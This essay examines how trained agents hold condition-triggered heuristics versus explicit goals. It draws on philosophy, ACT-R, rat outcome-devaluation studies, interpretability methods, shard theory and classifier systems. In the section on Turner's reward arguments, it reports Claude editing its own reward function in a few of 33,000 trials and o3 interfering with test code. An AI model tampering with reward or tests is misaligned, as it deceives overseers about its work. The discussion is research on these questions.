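# Procedural knowledge in trained agents: heuristics that fire on conditions, and how they are dug out of a network

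## Skills, rules and goals in a trained network

Procedural knowledge shows only in what an agent does under given conditions, and the agent's other parts cannot access it. People who speak grammatically but could not write down the grammar have this kind of knowledge. A neural network that has learned to play a game or cross a maze probably has a great deal of it, because training adjusts the network's weights until it acts well, without requiring a statement of what the actions are for. To predict how such an agent will act outside its training conditions, researchers therefore have to find out what it learned, which might be responses to particular situations, an aim with some means of pursuing it, or a mixture. Excavation means turning procedural knowledge into an explicit description that a person, or the agent itself, can use outside the situations that trigger that knowledge.

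Suppose two robot arms are trained to hold a cup. The first has only one rule, "if the cup is near, grasp." The second has a world-model, which represents its surroundings and how they change, and a planner, which searches for actions that lead to a specified outcome, in this case holding the cup. During training, the cup always stands in the same spot beside the gripper, and the trainer gives a point whenever the gripper holds it. Both arms collect every point, so nobody could use the training record to tell them apart.

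Now the trainer moves the cup behind a jar. The first arm's condition is no longer met, so it stays still. The second arm's planner finds another sequence: push the jar aside, reach, grasp. Then the trainer puts the cup back where it was but fills it with boiling water, so nobody wants the arm to hold it. She can stop the second arm from reaching by changing one entry from "hold the cup" to "leave the cup". The first arm has no such entry, so it keeps grasping the cup until someone removes the rule or trains it away.

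The first arm's rule is a heuristic, a learned computation that responds to some features of the situation and makes certain actions or outputs more likely. Holding the cup is its implicit goal, meaning an outcome the heuristic tends to produce but that nothing in the arm represents as an aim. The second arm has an explicit goal representation, an internal variable that stands for a wanted outcome and is used to plan or select actions, so changing the variable redirects behaviour. Real networks are unlikely to fit neatly into either category. One network can contain thousands of heuristics, some of which may provide input to a planner, and a large enough collection of heuristics can behave like a planner in a wide range of situations.

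### Knowing how, knowing that, and rules that fire

The distinction is older than machine learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, most academic philosophers since Gilbert Ryle in 1949 have held that knowing how to do something is largely independent of knowing facts about how to do it. Ryle's opponents, the intellectualists, hold that an act is intelligent because the person grasps some truth. Ryle replied that this leads to a regress. Considering a truth is itself something people do well or badly, since they can consider the wrong one. If doing it well required a prior act of considering, that act would require another, and nobody would ever act. He concluded that knowing-how is logically prior to knowing-that (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*). The point also applies to the second arm, whose planner searches by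 a procedure that the arm has no description of. Every agent has some procedural knowledge, but agents differ in how much other knowledge they have.

Ryle would not have called the first arm skilled. Bäckström and Gustafsson stress that he put skill and mere habit in different categories, which readers often overlook. A skilled performer adjusts what they do instead of repeating it by habit. Procedural knowledge as defined above covers both skill and habit. This is convenient for studying networks, but finding procedural knowledge in a network does not show whether that knowledge is rigid or adaptable.

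Psychologists turned the distinction into running programs. One is ACT-R, a simulation of human cognition that grew out of John R. Anderson's work at Carnegie Mellon University. The *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* (2011) defines declarative knowledge as what people are aware of knowing and can usually describe, and procedural knowledge as what they display in behaviour without being conscious of it. ACT-R stores facts, such as 4 + 3 = 7, in structures called chunks. Its procedural knowledge consists of productions, each of which pairs a condition with an action. Several productions often match the situation at once, but only one can fire at a time. The step that picks it is called conflict resolution.

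With thousands of rules in store, something has to bring up the relevant ones. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, proposes that each chunk or production has a level of readiness that follows Bayes' rule in logarithms:

activation = base level + contextual priming

The base level reflects the log odds that the item has been useful in the past, and the priming term reflects how much the present context shifts those odds. Anderson gives an example from a count of *New York Times* headlines. The word "AIDS" had a 1.8% chance of appearing on a given day, but a 75% chance if "virus" also appeared in a headline, which multiplies the odds by roughly 160. An item that is rarely useful can therefore become the most available one in the right context. Shard theory, a later account of trained agents, similarly describes how context activates computations that bid for or against plans.

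Anderson's group used about 500 production rules to simulate people writing recursive programs (functions defined in terms of themselves). In the group's tutoring software, performance on each rule improved gradually with practice. Anderson concluded that intelligence is nothing more than the accumulation and tuning of many such units, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The simulation shows that 500 rules are enough for the task, and the learning curves make it plausible that people have something like these rules, but neither result rules out that the mind also does something else.

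Productions in ACT-R typically test for a goal, a feature that a trained network may well lack. For example, a production might begin "if the goal is to add two digits in a column". The tutorial's first model counts from 2 to 4. A goal chunk holds the start and end numbers, memory holds the order of the numbers up to 6, and three productions do the counting. Changing the 4 to a 5 makes the same productions count one number further. ACT-R therefore couples procedural rules to an explicit goal representation, whereas "if the cup is near, grasp" amounts to a production without the goal test. The condition-action form alone does not show whether an agent has goals.

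ACT-R also differs from a trained network in where its rules come from. *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1982) describes a learner who begins with facts about the task and interprets them step by step; a process of "compilation" then builds the knowledge directly into procedures. A network that starts from random weights and learns from reward alone has no such first stage, so whoever extracts its rules has to write them for the first time rather than recover instructions it once followed.

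### What reward training leaves behind

A reward is a number that the training program computes, and it is tempting to suppose that an agent trained on that number comes to seek it. The mechanics give less support to this than one might expect. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, the network assigns a probability to each available action, the program draws an action from those probabilities, and after the reward R arrives the program changes the weights θ by

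Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to action a in situation s, and α is a small step size. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely in that situation. R only scales the step. It need not be an input to the network, and no term in the formula encodes reward in the network as a goal.

From this setting Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The updates build up routines such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the visual field, grab it". Turner also answers the thought that training selects for agents that get reward, and so must yield agents that want it. Selection for reward selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. If the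 goal is the only red object in the training environment, then an agent that heads for red things earns exactly as much as one that heads for the goal. (When the two come apart later and the agent competently follows the wrong one, researchers speak of goal misgeneralization.)

It is safe to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and that the network acquires some machinery that has this effect. A policy-gradient update changes the weights in the direction that most steeply raises the probability of the rewarded action. This may strengthen the computation that produced the action, but it may also weaken one that opposed it or build up one that had barely contributed, particularly when the action was an unlikely one that happened to be sampled. The argument is often summarized as the claim that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, which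 is not true in general for policy-gradient methods. Turner first wrote something close to this claim and corrected it in November 2022.

Some reinforcement learning theorems guarantee that, under certain conditions, an algorithm will reach the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that no real-world agent could survive the exploration these conditions require, because it would have to try everything once, including fatal actions. The theorems also concern which actions a policy takes, so a table of situations and responses can satisfy them without representing any reward.

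Large language models complicate the case because they have already read about reward by the time reinforcement learning begins, so training may strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. Turner concedes this in a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He still thinks the evidence favors his view, and cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude towards editing its own reward function, which Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials. That experiment tested only tampering, and Turner grants that there are no experimental data on models that choose actions for the sake of reward without tampering. One commenter replied that in some coding contexts OpenAI's o3 did aim at "solving the task" in a sense closer to reward than to the user's intention,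 and even interfered with test code. Reward training does not necessarily install a representation of reward or of any other aim, so experiments are needed to find out whether it did in a given network.

### Rats that press for food they no longer want

Psychologists had faced the same difficulty with animals. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. Edward Thorndike held that the food "stamps in" a link between the stimulus and the response without becoming part of what the rat learns. Edward Tolman held that the rat learns which action leads to which outcome. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) explains that the two accounts predict different behavior once the outcome changes in value, so an experiment can distinguish between them.

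The experiment is outcome devaluation, and Adams and Dickinson reported the first version of the relevant kind in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with illness. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it delivered no pellets. If pellets had arrived, the rats could have learned that pressing led to something unpleasant, and a drop in pressing could have reflected that new learning. Without pellets, a drop can only come from the rats combining two things they had already learned, that pressing yields pellets and that pellets are bad. A bare link between lever and pressing would not explain a drop, because pairing the pellets with illness did not change that link.

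Moderately trained rats pressed the lever less after its reward was devalued, but Adams found in 1982 that rats with much more training did not. Drummond and Niv give four daily sessions as typical for moderate training and fifteen for overtraining. Researchers call the moderately trained rats' pressing goal-directed and the overtrained rats' pressing habitual. Brain damage can reverse either result. Overtrained rats with lesions in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, stay sensitive to devaluation, while lesions in the prelimbic cortex make even moderately trained rats insensitive. Two partly separate systems, each able to take over when the other fails, would explain this.

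In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, matched the two kinds of behaviour to two kinds of learning algorithm. A model-free learner keeps one number Q(s, a) for each action in each situation, its estimate of the reward to come. After acting, it compares what it got with what it expected, and corrects the number:

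δ = r + V(s′) − Q(s, a), then Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · δ

where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) the estimated value of the new situation. A model-based learner stores which situation each action leads to and what reward is found there, and works out Q by searching forward through those steps whenever it has to choose.

In the lever task, pressing the lever delivers food to a tray (the "magazine"), and entering the tray obtains the food, with reward 1. After training, both learners value the lever press at 1. If the food then turns bad, the model-based learner sets the reward at the end of the branch to 0, searches, and gets a value of 0 for pressing. The model-free learner still values pressing at 1, because it can lower that value only through a new prediction error, and it has not pressed the lever since the food turned bad. It also can't correct the value by reasoning, because its value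 is a single sum that doesn't separate the contributions of different outcomes.

Daw and colleagues propose that when both systems are intact, each estimates its own uncertainty and the more certain one supplies the value. Search makes efficient use of a little experience, but it accumulates error with every step it looks ahead. Stored values need a lot of experience but almost no computation at the moment of choice. Search should therefore dominate early in training and close to the reward, and stored values after long training on actions further away. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Balleine and colleagues that fits this prediction. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When tested after a full meal, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain far less, so habit governed the first action and purpose the second. The evidence for the effect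 of distance is weaker than the evidence for the effect of overtraining. In one data set that Daw and colleagues rely on, the distance effect reached significance only after pooling several groups of animals, and they designed their simulations to reproduce the qualitative pattern rather than to fit the data numerically.

"Model-free" describes how a learning algorithm updates an agent, so the term is no evidence for or against an internal world-model in the trained network. A large network trained by a model-free algorithm might still develop one and search through it if doing so earned reward.

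### Reading and changing a network's internal numbers

Physiologists studying rats used lesions, but an experimenter can read and overwrite any number inside an artificial network. The network processes an input in layers, and the numbers each layer computes are its activations (unrelated to Anderson's use of the word). Activations change with the input, while weights stay fixed once training ends. In the convolutional networks common in image tasks, a layer's activations form a stack of grids called channels, each laid out like the picture. A channel might, for instance, hold high values wherever the picture contains a vertical edge.

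A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. To probe a robot arm's network for "the cup is behind the jar", a researcher records activations from many scenes, labels the scenes, fits the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. Success shows that the activations contain the information in a form a simple classifier can extract, but not that the network uses it. The cup's colour is present in the camera image, for example, so a probe may well recover it from the activations even if the arm's movements never depend on colour. A powerful probe may also compute the quantity from other information in the activations. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and running the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

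Finding out what a network uses requires an intervention, a deliberate change to its activations or weights that tests what they cause. The crudest intervention is ablation, in which the experimenter sets a channel to zero or to its average value and watches the behaviour. If an arm controlled by the network stops grasping, grasping depended on that channel in some way. But holding a channel at zero may put the rest of the network into a state that never occurs in normal operation, so the failure may reflect general damage. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is also ambiguous, because another part of the network may do the same job.

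Swapping activations between inputs is a more delicate method. The experimenter saves the activations from a scene with the cup on the left, then runs the network on a scene with the cup on the right and replaces the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones. If the arm now reaches left, those activations carried the difference that directs the reach. Using activations the network itself produces reduces the risk of simply damaging it, but the result covers only the kind of difference that the two scenes contained. In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen pattern to the activations and checks whether behaviour shifts in the predicted direction. Success shows that the pattern is enough to shift the behaviour, but not that the network ordinarily produces the behaviour that way. A large enough push can also drive a network through states it would never enter unaided.

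Even when a clean intervention steers behavior, a researcher can mistake a trigger for a goal. Writing "near" into the variable that feeds the first arm's rule makes the gripper close, although the arm contains no goal.

### Three tests

The cup, the rats and the tools suggest three questions about any trained agent. The first is whether its behaviour changes when the outcome loses its value. This is harder to test in a network, which has no appetite to manipulate. The experimenter needs an instruction or an input that can make the outcome unwanted, and must not retrain the network between that change and the test, for the same reason that the rats got no pellets in the final phase. An agent trained on one fixed outcome may have no such input. In that case, we would expect its behaviour to stay the same, and the evidence must come mainly from interventions.

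If an agent has an explicit goal representation, editing that one variable should make the rest of its behaviour adapt to the new value, as happens with the end slot in ACT-R's counting model. Replacing "cup" with "spoon" in the second arm's specification changes the direction of the reach, the route round the jar, the grip and the stopping point to suit the spoon. Writing "near" into the first arm produces only one grasp, possibly at empty air.

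Another test is whether the competence carries over to situations that never triggered it in training. The result depends largely on which situations are chosen. A heuristic with a broad condition, such as "move towards anything cup-shaped", will cope with many new positions of the cup, and a planner with a faulty world-model will fail at some of them. The informative situations are those in which the suspected heuristic and the suspected goal would lead to different actions. An agent can also pass this test and fail the first, because a rule with a broad enough condition will find the cup in a strange kitchen but will also grasp it when nobody wants it held any more.

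## A thought experiment: the agent alarmed by noises at night

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in his 2022 essay *Value Formation* that a trained agent with a planner would have to extract the knowledge contained in its own heuristics. Alex Turner commented that he could parse this claim but could not easily think of an example. Ruthenis replied with a story about a person alone in a forest.

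A camper is resting at night in an unfamiliar place and hears a series of crunching sounds nearby. One learned computation in the camper's mind, which Ruthenis calls a shard (a term he takes from Turner and Quintin Pope), responds to exactly this combination. It raises an alarm and prompts plans to look towards the noise and get ready for a fight. The shard checks the conditions internally and passes only the result to the rest of the mind, so the camper suddenly feels on guard and may not know why.

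The camper lacks two separate pieces of knowledge. The first is procedural knowledge of the rule, which is which sounds, in which places, set off which response. The second is knowledge of the rule's purpose, which Ruthenis calls implicit knowledge. Being on guard makes a predator less likely to surprise the camper, so the shard's implicit goal is to avoid ambush. Someone could know the rule well without knowing its purpose, as people do with many safety rules they learned from their parents.

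### Recovering the rule and its purpose

The simplest way to uncover the rule is to think back. The camper remembers that they heard those noises in those circumstances, that something inside them reacted, and that an animal then attacked. They conclude that the reaction helped, and they add "beware of sounds like this at night" to their world-model.

They can now use the knowledge while planning, for example by not camping beside a waterfall, where running water would drown out footsteps. They can teach it to a child who has never slept outdoors and has no such shard. They can also extend it to settings without crunching sounds. Ruthenis imagines an alien world where one has to "listen" to magnetic fields, and a conflict inside a bureaucracy, where small oddities may come before an attack. They could do none of this with the shard alone, because it fires only when its own conditions hold.

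Recovering the shard's purpose is even more useful. A camper who asks "how can I make sure nothing ambushes me?" will think to look out for strange smells or tall grass that moves silently, neither of which triggers the shard.

An agent can more reliably remember when a heuristic fired than work out what it was good for. The camper in Ruthenis's example can learn the alarm's purpose from an actual attack. But if only one alarm in fifty comes before an attack, the camper will remember forty-nine false alarms for every real one, and may reasonably decide that the alarm is useless. It could still be well worth keeping, since the camper loses only a little sleep to each false alarm and could die in an attack that came without warning.

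The camper can also probe the shard by vividly imagining the scene. This gives the shard much the same input as the real thing, so it fires, and the camper feels uneasy even at home. Ruthenis calls this "spoofing" the mental context. The unease can improve the camper's predictions, because it serves as evidence that raises the world-model's estimate of the chance of an attack, though the camper could not explain the estimate. So an accurate prediction doesn't prove that the knowledge behind it has become explicit. Neither does a rule such as "in a situation like this, trust your instincts", since it uses the shard as a black box.

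To learn what the rule contains, the camper has to imagine variations of the scene, such as the same sounds by day, the same sounds in their own garden, or a different sound in the same forest. The changes that make the alarm disappear show what the rule depends on. Experimenters do something similar when they feed a network slightly altered inputs. The method fails if the camper can't imagine the right sound in enough detail or never thinks to try the scene that matters.

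The purpose is harder to identify, because the same alarm could also protect the camper's food or deter thieves. Ruthenis admits that several explanations fit the alarm and simply picks one. Choosing properly would take scenes in which the possible purposes would lead to different behavior, such as crunching sounds near a food store while the camper sits safely up a tree.

### How the planner comes to have only hunches

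*Value Formation* embeds the idea in a toy model, which explains why an agent's own planner might be unable to read its heuristics. The agent has a world-model W, a web of variables connected by cause and effect. Some are fine-grained, such as "atom", and some are coarse, such as "spider". A heuristic h is a function from part of the world-model to some of the agent's actions:

h: W′ → A′

For the forest shard, W′ consists of the time of day, the familiarity of the place and the nearby sounds, while A′ consists of looking around and preparing to fight. Ruthenis assumes that, together, the agent's heuristics already do much better than chance, earning perhaps half of the available reward.

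Heuristics can conflict. A tired camper presumably also has one that favours lying still, which is incompatible with jumping up. Each heuristic therefore has an activation strength, which depends on the current state of the world-model, and it posts this number to a channel that all the heuristics share. Some function of what is in the channel decides which heuristics act. The channel also lets one heuristic respond to another's signal instead of recomputing the same features. Strengths need not share a scale. If one heuristic ranges from 0 to 10 and another from 30 to 500, the first always loses to the second. Ruthenis leaves the deciding function open and allows that it might be as complicated as a negotiation, in which case knowing all the strengths would not be enough to predict what the agent will do.

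Training then adds a planner, which Ruthenis calls general-purpose search. It takes the world-model and target values for a list of variables, and returns the actions that should bring those variables as close to their targets as possible. Because it searches the model rather than the world, its plans can only be as good as the model.

Ruthenis sees two reasons why training might not make reward the planner's target. The world-model may have no variable for whatever produces the reward, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genes. Even if it has one, a planner that took over and aimed straight at reward would bypass the knowledge stored in the heuristics, which the world-model lacks. The camper's planner would have no reason to get up when something crunched. Performance would fall, and Ruthenis assumes that training is greedy, making only changes that help immediately, so it would not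 make this one.

He expects training to connect the planner to the two parts of the agent that have a consistent format, the world-model and the channel. The channel gives the planner only a hunch, a strong push for vigilance without information about which sounds matter or why. The planner can't get that information because each heuristic developed separately, and in this model nothing in training favoured a common internal layout.

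Training could improve on hunches either by rewriting the heuristics in a readable form, one at a time, or by making the planner better at working out from outside what they do. Ruthenis thinks the second would be quicker, because one general skill would work on every heuristic. The planner would record which heuristics fire together, which suppress each other and what happens afterwards, and it would run the world-model on hypothetical situations to see how the heuristics respond. The camper uses the same two methods, recollection and imagination. The claim about speed is plausible, but Ruthenis does not estimate how many training steps either route would take, and notes that the answer could depend on the training scheme.

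Meanwhile, the heuristics steer the planner. They may determine which problem it works on, as pain does when a person can think only about how to stop it. They may bias its search, as when a person avoids considering plans that involve something frightening. Or they may override its output, as when someone staggers back from a snake before deciding to.

### Juice, friends and bids

The term "shard" comes from *The shard theory of human values* by Pope and Turner, which describes human values as sets of heuristics that activate in particular contexts. In an interview with Pope, the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2023) introduced the theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

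Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. Drinking some triggers a reward, which strengthens the computations that led there, such as grabbing a pouch within reach. Later the baby learns to move around until a pouch comes into view, and later still to model where a pouch might be. This forms a juice-shard, a cluster of computations that become active in juice-related situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, gives a social example. Someone sees a friend smile, which triggers a reward, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it ("tell a joke", "spend time with this friend"), forming a friendship-shard. Both examples assume that learning credits the right thoughts, which a simple policy-gradient update does not guarantee.

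When several shards are active, the agent still has to settle on one plan, a process Pope and Turner describe as bidding. The juice-shard fires in the way that used to make juice-getting plans more likely. They call this a bid for plans that the world-model predicts will end in juice, and the shard may also bid against other plans. The rule "if a pouch is near, grab it" supports one movement, whereas a shard that responds to the world-model's predictions of juice can support a route the baby has never taken. The term "shard" therefore covers anything from a reflex to something close to a goal.

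One reader of the essay noticed that this resembles a popular account of the lamprey, a parasitic fish. In that account, each region of the lamprey's pallium, the forerunner of the cerebral cortex, handles one behaviour, such as tracking prey or fleeing, and sends the striatum a bid that is stronger when the situation suits that behaviour. The basal ganglia, which include the striatum, inhibit every behaviour by default and release only the one with the strongest bid. The reader thought the resemblance supported shard theory. A critic counted such overlaps against the theory, arguing that hardly any of its true claims were new and that its private vocabulary cut it off from existing research on minds made of many agents.

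The first reader also asked how many neurons make up a shard, whether that number changes over time, how often a shard's neurons fire together, and whether training ever moves a neuron from one shard to another. Pope and Turner's essay gives no formula for a bid and no rule for combining bids. Almost any choice fits the theory as it stands, because one can always say afterwards that the winning shard bid more.

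Cognitive scientists have raised a different objection. The essay *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* finds that the theory fits conditioning quite well but leaves out top-down influence. For example, one brain network draws attention to whatever is striking in the surroundings, while another directs it according to current goals, as when a student decides to concentrate on a lecture. A commenter with 23 years in computational neuroscience added that explicit goals change how shards compete. He wrote that people choose these goals through a separate process, and that one shard's complex computations, such as predicted outcomes, cannot stay hidden from the others because they pass through consciousness. If he is right, the forest shard may suit a quick alarm but is a poor model for much of human thought. A person choosing between two careers is conscious of most of the relevant predictions.

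### Rules that pay for their turn

Decades before shard theory, computer scientists built systems in which rules placed bids. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, describes one scheme for classifier systems, which are programs made of many condition-action rules. The rules post messages, which can satisfy the conditions of other rules. Holland's problem was how to credit early moves. If a rule acts now and success comes ten steps later, the system needs a way to give that rule a share of the credit.

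Every rule carries a number called its strength. When a rule's condition holds, it makes a bid, which depends on its strength and on its specificity, meaning how much its condition demands. The reason for including specificity is that a rule that demands more information is more likely to suit the situation at hand. Holland counts the specified features, while *A critical review of classifier systems* gives a version that uses the proportion of specified features. With 0.1 as the constant, that version is

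bid = 0.1 × specificity × strength

Suppose the camper were a classifier system with four features to test. A general rule, "if it is night and there is a noise, lie still", tests two of them, so its specificity is 0.5. With a strength of 200 it bids 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10. A narrower rule, "if it is night, the forest is unfamiliar, the noise is crunching and it is close, get up and look", tests all four and has specificity 1. Its strength is only 120, but it bids 0.1 × 1 × 120 = 12 and wins. (Some versions draw the winner at random in proportion to the bids, in which case the narrow rule would win about 55% of the time.)

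The winner then gives up its bid. Its strength drops from 120 to 108, and the 12 points are split equally among the rules whose messages helped to satisfy its condition, such as one that turned raw sound into the message "crunching". If there were two such rules, each gets 6. The loser gives up nothing and stays at 200. On the next step the winner may regain its points from rules that respond to its own message, or from the environment if a reward arrives. A rule therefore keeps its strength only if it belongs to chains of action that end in reward, and the system does not need to store those chains.

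The arithmetic connects this to learning from reward more generally. Write k for 0.1 × specificity, and suppose the rule has a single supplier. After a win,

new strength = old strength − bid + reward + next winner's bid

and multiplying through by k gives

new bid = old bid + k · (reward + next winner's bid − old bid)

This update has the same form as the one a model-free learner uses to correct its stored value Q(s, a). A bid is in effect a running estimate of the income that follows from acting, and it has the same weakness as the habits of overtrained rats. Suppose the narrow rule bids 30 because getting up regularly earned 30, and the camper then moves to an island without predators, where getting up earns nothing. The bid falls only when the rule wins and loses money, by a tenth each time, so after ten pointless alarms the rule still bids about 10.

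Holland argues that the payments weed out rules that post false messages. Suppose a rule posts "crunching" when nothing crunched. It pays its own bid each time, but the rule that responds to the message also checks the environment and often doesn't fire. The false rule then receives no payment, and it loses strength until it can no longer compete. Payments should also help general rules coexist with their exceptions. When the narrow rule outbids "lie still" on a dangerous night, the general rule doesn't lose strength by making a mistake, so both survive.

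This last prediction has not held up well. In *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered*, Wilson experimented with a simplified classifier system and found that competitive bidding neither improved performance nor encouraged such hierarchies of defaults and exceptions. He also concluded that specificity should not affect the amount a rule pays. One possible reason follows from the update above. A rule that regularly earns 30 ends up bidding 30 whatever its specificity, because a broad rule accumulates more strength (600 here, against 300 for the narrow one). Once both rules have settled, the exception no longer has its intended advantage. Wilson cautions that his simplified system may not reflect the standard one, and he found that default hierarchies can form under a somewhat different algorithm.

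Under this scheme, a rule that never wins keeps its strength, because only winning rules give any up. The patent *Method of controlling a classifier system* deals with this by adding taxes on strength: one on every rule, one on rules whose conditions hold, and one on rules whose messages the system accepts. Whether losing weakens a shard depends on details of this kind, which shard theory does not specify, though shard theorists often assume that a shard will weaken if others override it often enough.

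The classifier system also contains something that looks like a goal. Credit travels back one link per repetition, so a chain of n steps needs about n repetitions before credit reaches its first rule. Holland shortens this with a general rule, such as "going home", that stays active throughout a plan while the detailed rules vary with where the car is and which errands remain. Because the general rule is still active on arrival, it gains strength from the final reward and can pass credit to the rule that started the plan the next time that rule fires. Its message also organizes the other rules for as long as it lasts. But the message is closer to the alarm in the forest than to a planner's target, because nothing in the system searches for a way home, and someone who moved house would have to wait for new rules to gain strength.

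Norman and Long also built alarms, but theirs belong to an agent that already has explicit goals. An agent that sets its own goals can have far too many to plan for at once, so Norman and Long (1995), in *Alarms*, give each goal a function f(t) for its intensity over time, and the planner considers the goal only when the intensity passes a threshold. The threshold rises when the agent is busy. They tested the mechanism on a simulated warehouse agent. Suppose an order is due at five o'clock and takes two hours to prepare, but the goods would spoil if taken out of storage before noon. The alarm starts at a low intensity at noon and rises in a straight line to its maximum at three, the latest time the agent can begin. An unexpected opportunity or danger temporarily raises the intensity.

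An alarm's maximum reflects how much its goal matters. In one of their examples, a hero wants his lunch and also wants to save a woman tied to the railway tracks. Both alarms are close to their maximum, but the maximum for saving her is much higher. This agent could explain why it had become alert, because each alarm comes with its goal attached. The alarm in Ruthenis's camper has no goal attached, and excavation amounts to working out what that goal is. His model also has no counterpart to the warehouse agent's threshold, which keeps a limited planner from being interrupted every time a heuristic fires.

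### Value compilation

Suppose the camper has now worked out three purposes: avoid ambush, escape from fights that cannot be won, and live where there is plenty of prey. Ruthenis proposes that a capable agent would use these as clues to more general purposes. Just as the urge to be on guard pointed to avoiding ambush, the three purposes might point to something like "avoid death". Combined with "make my loved ones happy" and "gather resources for the tribe", that might lead to "human prosperity is important". He calls this process value compilation, and it would happen in the agent's own thinking after its heuristics have formed, without further training.

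*Value Formation* describes each recovered goal as a variable in the agent's world-model and a target value for it. In the basic step, the agent finds that two of its heuristics, by controlling variables x and y, jointly keep a later variable z near a particular value. It concludes that this was their purpose and pursues that value of z directly. The new goal is roughly as strong as the two old ones combined.

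The agent also stops caring about x and y for their own sake. Ruthenis illustrates this with a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection he decides that he really values high status, and he would now happily trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. As a child he would have found the trade absurd. He could equally have decided that he valued comfort, or being reminded of home, and would then have refused the trade. Ruthenis grants that several unified goals may be consistent with the same starting heuristics.

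Some goals, such as a taste in fruit and an opinion about commas, share no later variable and will probably coexist without affecting each other. When two goals interfere without merging, the agent needs a way to weigh them against each other. Ruthenis suggests using the activation strengths in the channel, with the planner looking for plans that keep their expected sum low. But the camper could then quiet the alarm more easily with earplugs than with a lookout. A sensible planner would treat the alarm as evidence of danger, not as the thing to minimize. Turner similarly doubted that a planner would pursue low activations as an end in itself. Ruthenis replied that his argument only requires heuristics to favour some states of the world-model over others.

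If one goal always overrides another, the agent can try breaking one of them back down into the goals it grew out of. A wish to smoke conflicts with a wish to stay healthy, but it may have grown out of wanting to relax and feel cool, and a stylish fidget toy might satisfy both. This also helps when a concept turns out to refer to nothing. Someone who loses their faith may recall that they sought a higher purpose and a community, and look for those elsewhere.

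The order in which an agent's heuristics fire can affect the values it settles on. Someone might enjoy looking at spiders, enjoy reading about them, and panic when one is near, all with equal strength. In a country with few spiders the panic rarely fires, so the person concludes "I like spiders". After moving somewhere full of them, they may add "from a distance" or learn to suppress the fear. If all three tendencies had fired equally often from the start, they might have decided only that spiders are quite interesting but unnerving. Ruthenis suspects that these effects of order last in people, because a merged value that earns rewards becomes a shard of its own while the old ones fade. An agent with frozen weights would keep its original heuristics and could start again from them.

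Some heuristics act on the process itself. A person may refuse any line of thought that ends in hating their friends, and a heuristic with this kind of veto will influence the final goals more than its ordinary strength would suggest. Other heuristics may count for very little, and it is unclear whether some, such as one for folding blankets, are small values or only skills. After some hesitation, Ruthenis accepts that the blanket heuristic is both, though too weak to matter much. But if every competence is also a hint about what the agent is for, then an agent trained heavily on chess should take seriously the hypothesis that it values winning at chess, even though it might just be good at the game.

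The goal "avoid ambush" would affect behaviour differently from the shard it came from. In a forest where the camper is almost certain that no predators live, the crunching still sets off the alarm, but a camper who has adopted the goal can dismiss it. Their behaviour follows the value of the outcome, as in the moderately trained rats, even though the old response still fires.

### Turner's objections

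Turner liked the essay's questions but disputed many of its answers. His broadest complaint was that Ruthenis relied on what selection would favour. Turner wrote that a heuristic reflects the fact that certain actions earned reward in certain past situations, and that even this depends on the learning algorithm being a good one. Ruthenis answered that he had tried to ask, at each point, which small change would improve the agent. He did so in parts of his model, including the argument that training would not wire the planner directly to reward. But he defended the drive towards a single goal by the merits of the finished design, arguing that an agent aimed at reward would, given time, be at least as good as any collection of shards because it could construct whatever shards it needed. Gradient descent does not compare finished designs, and although Ruthenis sketched a route of small steps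 towards his, he did not show that each step would raise reward.

In another objection, Turner asked how an "explicit" world-model differs from a network in which a circuit that detects cats is connected to one that represents animals. Ruthenis replied that the difference is access. If the planner can use the concept "cat" in any plan, the concept belongs to the world-model. He then noticed that if the world-model contains only what is consciously accessible and in a consistent format, procedural knowledge lies outside it by definition. He called his definition "kind of circular" and accepted the consequence.

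If the claim that the planner cannot read the heuristics is true by definition, we learn nothing about trained agents from it. This circularity is a limited problem, though, because an experimenter can test access by checking whether a piece of information affects behaviour only in the situations that trigger one heuristic, or also in planning for quite different ones. Access may well be a matter of degree, with some information reaching a few other circuits and some reaching most of them.

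Turner also doubted that heuristics would be so opaque. An agent trained to predict its own future would learn that it tends to stop and stare at doughnuts, whatever it had planned to do in the shop. Heuristics might also share machinery, since it would be wasteful for five of them to each work out whether the far side of a room is reachable. Ruthenis accepted the point about sharing but said that it would not reveal what any heuristic was for. He also replied that modelling a shard from its outward behaviour does not make the shard itself readable. That is fair, but an agent that predicts its own stops at the doughnut counter has still learned something useful about itself, even if it knows nothing about the mechanism. Experimenters can test this kind of self-knowledge in language models by asking them about their own trained habits.

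Turner and Ruthenis disagreed less than it first appeared about what drives the excavation. Turner suspected that planning machinery grows out of heuristics that control it, and he saw no reason why it should then take control instead of serving shards that had become more general. Ruthenis agreed about the likely origin. He also changed his mind about why shards merge, and now thought that the tendency comes from training, which builds it into any sufficiently advanced mind, and not from the shards themselves. He pictured an agent with shards for acting quickly in familiar surroundings and a single-minded planner above them for strategy and unfamiliar surroundings.

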